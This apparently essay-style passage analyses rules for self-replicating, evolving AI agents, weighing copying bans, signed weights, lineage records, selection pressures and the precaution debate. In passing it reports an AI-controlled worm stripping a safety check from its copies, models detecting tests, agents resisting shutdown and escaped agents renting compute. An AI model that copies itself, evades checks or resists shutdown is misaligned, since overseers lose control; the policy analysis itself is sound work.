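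People can easily evade this kind of rule. An employee might approve every request without reading it, or write a script that does the copying on the agent's behalf. A developer could also delete a model and train a similar one from the same data, which passes on many of the same traits without any copying. Some people will simply ignore the rule. Jacobstein points out that even a ban that is 99.99% effective leaves development to the 0.01% who evade it. Controls on nuclear weapons have partly worked because the raw materials are scarce, but open-weight files are not. The processors that run large models are harder to obtain, so they are a better place to enforce a ban.

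A strict ban would stop some research on the danger itself. Experimenters learned how well models can copy themselves by telling them to do it, and the AI-controlled worm was useful evidence because its makers let it spread through an isolated network. A workable rule would exempt experiments in sealed environments, as the Foresight guidelines do for mutation. Ordinary commercial services would lose little, because a company can start the instances it needs without letting its models do so.

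### Controlling heritable variation

A rule could instead allow replication only if every copy is identical to an approved original. The usual tool would be a digital signature. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the approved files and signs it with a secret key. Any computer can recompute the fingerprint, check the signature, and block the files from running if even one digit has changed.

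An inspector could quickly check whether copies are identical, and requiring them to be would make safety tests more informative. Evidence about one copy applies to all the others if they are identical and run in similar conditions. Once copies start to change, each new variant needs at least some testing of its own.

Deciding what to sign is difficult. If the signature covers only the weights, an agent can still pass on changes through its prompts, tools and memory. If it covers everything later copies could inherit, an agent that saves a note to its memory no longer matches the approved original. The developer would then have to ban lasting memory, sign each update to it or prevent copies from inheriting it.

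The check also has to run somewhere the agent cannot reach. The AI-controlled worm removed a faulty safety check from some of its copies, and an agent could likewise remove a signature check from its own code. A cloud company or a processor could run the check before starting a program, but neither would stop an agent on a machine whose owner had turned the check off.

A signature confirms only that nobody has altered a model's files, so signed copies can be identical and still harmful. Signing also doesn't end selection, because if two companies each sign a different model, customers can still choose one until the other disappears.

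Taken literally, this rule would do the most damage to useful research. It would prohibit fine-tuning, adapters, merges and experiments in which agents rewrite their own code. It would even rule out Tierra if the law counted Ray's programs as AI. According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues want the milder step of recording where adapters and merges came from and reviewing them. Such records soon become large. If every model in a line is a merge of two others, a model six generations down can have 64 different ancestors in the first generation. If one of those is found to have a hidden fault, the records would at least show which later models to examine.

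### Controlling selection

A company that keeps the better of two models is selecting, so a ban on selection would end AI development. A regulator can instead influence which traits succeed. The arithmetic markets, where agents' prompts evolved while their weights stayed fixed, are evidence that this can work. Agents became accurate when the markets charged them for errors, but charging for text made them useless. Müller and colleagues propose routine tests for deception, which would put deceptive systems at a disadvantage when developers decide what to keep.

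An inspector can read a company's selection rules, such as which tests a model must pass and what the company does with models that fail. Selection is much harder to see in a market where millions of people make their own choices. Suppose two variants are equally common and one leaves 1% more descendants than the other. Its share rises from 50% to about 50.25% in one generation. Even an inspector who knew the original share exactly would need a random sample of about 155,000 copies to bring the usual 95% margin of error down to the size of that change. An inspector who sampled only a few hundred copies could wait many generations before detecting a shift.

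Deception tests can also favour models that recognise when they are being tested. Changing the tests often and hiding some of them would help, but the benefit depends on how well evaluators can tell such models from honest ones.

Controlling selection hinders research very little, because scientists can still make and compare variants. But it requires someone with the power to reward or remove those variants. Once agents reproduce in an open environment, nobody sets the standard of success. People can then influence selection only by attacking the copies they find or making computers harder to infect, and both actions favour variants that can evade them.

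### Why both sides would bar self-replicating agents from the wild

Müller and colleagues think uncontrolled evolution of AI may be close, while Boudry thinks present techniques are not about to produce it. Both still support at least a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild, which Müller and colleagues proposed and Boudry endorses in *What Does AI Want?*.

Boudry worries about what self-replicating machinery can do after a few million generations of competition and selection. He accepts that it may not want to hurt anyone, but notes that viruses do harm without any such intent. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he also says that AI will plausibly go feral at some point, through an accident or a deliberate release. Müller and colleagues share the concern about selection, and add that an efficient replicator would divert resources from people. They also think unauthorised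 copying could lead to evolution.

Part of their disagreement about timing concerns what still limits AI evolution. In the April article, as The Brighter Side of News summarises it, Müller and colleagues acknowledged that known agents could not fully self-replicate, that people still provided the maintenance AI systems need, and that deployment policy still limited open-ended evolution. In July, they wrote that AI systems had "already achieved self-replication without explicit prompting". If policy is one of the main barriers left, Boudry's confidence depends partly on people keeping the kind of rule that both sides recommend.

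The ban would also give up little, so people can agree on it without agreeing on the odds. Suppose an escape would do 10,000 times as much harm as the ban. The ban is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an escape by more than 0.01 percentage points, so someone who thinks it lowers the chance by 10 points and someone who thinks it lowers it by only 0.1 should both support it. Jacobstein's case against self-replicating nanomachines has the same structure, since factories could make nearly everything people want without any machine that reproduces on its own.

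Rob Brooks argues in Open Forum that the fear of self-replicating AI is an evolutionary fear even when nobody mentions evolution. That describes Boudry's reasoning well, since he sees a ban on copying in the wild as a practical way to prevent evolution there. But people also have good reason to fear a fast-spreading computer worm that never changes, and the same ban would cover it without any theory of evolution.

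The agreement covers only AI that replicates in the wild. Müller and colleagues want the reproduction of all AI systems under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete", in the words of the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Taken literally, this would end the release of open-weight models, because developers cannot control files that other people have downloaded. Boudry regards what those people do with the models as breeding, and he endorses a ban on agents that copy themselves.

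### The dispute over precaution

Boudry supports the ban but objects to one of the arguments for it. In their reply to him, Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle as stated in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under that principle, governments should not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective measures against damage that could be serious or irreversible. Müller and colleagues go further, arguing that because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, the only acceptable course is to address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

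Boudry answers that people who apply the principle count the dangers of a new technology and ignore the harm of doing without it. He blames the principle for opposition to nuclear power, which he says led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuel pollution. He also blames the ban on Golden Rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A, for tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. Denmark and other countries suspended a COVID-19 vaccine over fears of blood clots, and he says they overlooked that the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did.

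The Rio wording partly answers this objection, because it recommends only cost-effective measures, and a measure that does more harm than good is not cost-effective. The worst-case rule has no such limit, and it is unclear how to apply it when both choices could end badly. Jacobstein warned that overly strict treaties on nanotechnology could disadvantage only the countries that follow them. A broad ban on evolving AI could similarly weaken the developers best placed to defend against someone who ignored it.

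Disagreement about how much a rule would reduce the chance of an escape can matter more for a broad rule than for a narrow one. In the earlier example, a narrow ban was worth its cost even to someone who expected it to reduce that chance by only a tenth of a percentage point. Suppose a broader rule prevents no more escapes but costs a hundred times as much, because it also restricts fine-tuning and open weights. It would have to reduce the chance by a full percentage point to be worth its cost. Someone who expects a reduction of ten points should still support it, but someone who expects a tenth of a point should oppose it, even though both should support the narrow ban.

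Boudry accepts some precaution. He notes that even the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a persistent critic of the precautionary principle, accepts an "anti-catastrophe principle" for terrible and irreversible risks. Boudry also grants that if the warnings about AI are right, no benefit would justify risking civilisation. But he questions whose warnings to trust. He argues that predicting a superintelligent system's goals takes knowledge of psychology and biology as well as machine learning. This is a fair point about AI researchers in general, but a weaker one against Müller and Szathmáry, who are evolutionary biologists.

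They also disagree about what regulation can prevent. Boudry doubts Müller and colleagues' claim that people already knew every route by which a disease like COVID-19 could emerge. He says that many epidemiologists expected the next pandemic to come from influenza, and that a ban on exotic animal markets would have lowered the risk without removing it. He expects it to be just as hard to predict which feral AI systems would cause trouble. If he is right, a list of forbidden variants would always be incomplete, which is a reason to forbid uncontrolled replication in general.

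Rules can also change as evidence accumulates. In the 1970s, American biologists adopted guidelines for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. The Foresight Institute reports that the authorities gradually relaxed these guidelines, and that privately funded laboratories voluntarily kept submitting their plans for review. A broad AI rule with regular reviews would be less burdensome than a permanent one if the danger turned out to be small.

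### Rana and Singh's thresholds

Rana and Singh agree with Müller and colleagues about the kind of danger but think regulators need something they can measure. In their July 2026 letter, they propose checking a deployment for replication, heredity, variation, selection and access to outside resources. Current rules mostly concern what a model can do and how people intend to use it, but Rana and Singh would ask, "Can this system become a lineage?"

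One argument for urgency uses the example of Continual Harness, a system in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during one uninterrupted run. The system can combine these changes with updates to the underlying model. A test of the model before the run would not cover the agent that exists at the end.

For high-impact systems, Rana and Singh would require developers to keep lineage records covering prompts, memories, tool libraries, adapters, merges and deployment settings. The records would also cover reward models, which score a system's behaviour during training and so help determine which traits selection favours. An investigator who found a dangerous agent could then trace its ancestors, identify the change that made it dangerous and look for other agents that had inherited that change.

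The proposal would then make release depend on several conditions. An agent would not be allowed to obtain cloud computing on its own or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant would carry a signature that the developer could revoke, and would run in a sandbox with an independent log of its riskiest actions. Each would also have to pass shutdown tests under conditions unlike those of its training.

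Rana and Singh call these conditions thresholds, but none of them includes a number, and the letter reports no data. The limits on cloud computing and self-deployment can work as simple prohibitions, but the five-part assessment is harder to apply that way. A coding assistant would have all five properties if it started helper agents, saved notes for later sessions, rewrote its own tools and used a web browser, and if its company kept whichever version customers preferred. So would many ordinary products. The assessment can separate dangerous deployments from harmless ones only if it measures how strongly each property is present.

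A useful measure would be the average number of unapproved working copies each instance makes. If the average is 0.8, a single escaped instance leads to about five instances in total, counting itself, before the line dies out. At 0.95 the total is about 20. Above 1, the population can keep growing until it runs out of suitable computers. Experiments have measured how often agents succeed at copying themselves onto prepared targets, but the average also depends on how often agents try and how quickly defenders remove them. Averages of 0.95 and 1.05 would be hard to tell apart in a test but have very different consequences.

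Regulators would also need to know how often an agent's changes to itself result in a working copy, how many generations a change lasts, and how much it affects the number of descendants. Laboratory studies have measured some of these values for small models and prompts. Nobody has established these values for the agents companies now deploy, or shown that a high score on the five properties predicts harm.

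Shutdown tests also have a statistical limit. To be 95% confident that an agent resists shutdown less than once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 successful shutdowns in a row, in conditions that represent real use. If the true rate is one in 10,000 and a million copies are told to shut down, about a hundred will still resist. This supports Müller and colleagues' warning that breeders who judge AI by its behaviour can miss rare failures. Heritable variation adds to the problem, because tests of a parent are weaker evidence about offspring that have rewritten part of their code.

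### Six cases under three rules

A copying ban along the lines of the Beijing statement would prohibit an AI system from copying itself or creating a successor without a person's explicit approval. An evolution ban would prohibit anyone from running AI systems that pass on differences that affect how many descendants they leave. A combined rule would keep the copying ban, require developers to record heritable changes, and allow automated evolution only in a sealed environment, with a person reviewing anything before it leaves.

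| Case | Copying ban | Evolution ban | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company serves identical instances of one model | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A worm spreads by exact copying | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A laboratory evolves prompts | Allowed, because the researchers' program makes the copies | Forbidden | Allowed if sealed and recorded |
| Agents rewrite their own code and add the results to an archive | Allowed if one approval covers the whole run | Forbidden | Allowed if sealed and recorded, with the same approval |
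| People fine-tune and merge open-weight models | Allowed | Forbidden, though each person makes only a few changes | Allowed with records of ancestry |
| Agents' edited successors compete for a compute budget | Forbidden unless a person approves the successors | Forbidden | Allowed only with approval, in a sealed environment with a fixed budget |

A ban on evolution would wrongly permit the worm, and it would also stop two kinds of laboratory research that people control. A narrower ban, on only the evolution that nobody directs, would allow most work on prompts. It would also allow the self-rewriting archive, because people choose the tests. But it would still permit the worm, and inspectors would have to decide whether anyone was directing each process. In the arithmetic markets, for example, the researchers set the payments but did not specify which prompts should win.

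How the copying ban applies to the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive depends on what counts as approval. Its developers approved a process and then let it run for 80 rounds. If a regulator accepts that as explicit approval, a company could approve a process that produces millions of successors. If every successor needs its own approval, people could manage 80 decisions, but in a larger search they would soon be approving code they had not read. The combined rule reduces this problem by reserving careful review for the few variants that people want to take out and use.

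Competition for a compute budget can be contained or dangerous, depending on where the budget comes from. If a company fixes the total and can delete every file, the agents can displace one another but cannot outgrow the computers it gives them. Suppose instead that the agents can earn money to rent computers, and each generation can rent 10% more than the last. After 25 generations the population has grown more than tenfold, and the company no longer decides how much computing it gets. Rana and Singh's ban on obtaining cloud computing would prevent this without requiring proof that the agents were evolving.

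Open-weight models are the hardest case for the combined rule. The copying ban does not apply, since people make the copies, and enforcing the evolution ban would mean policing thousands of hobbyists whose individual changes are mostly harmless. A platform that hosts models can refuse to list any adapter or merge without a record of its ancestry, but people can falsify the records or exchange files elsewhere. A single developer controls the copying, modification and selection of a model only until its weights are published, so a government that wanted Müller and colleagues' centralised control would have to intervene before then.
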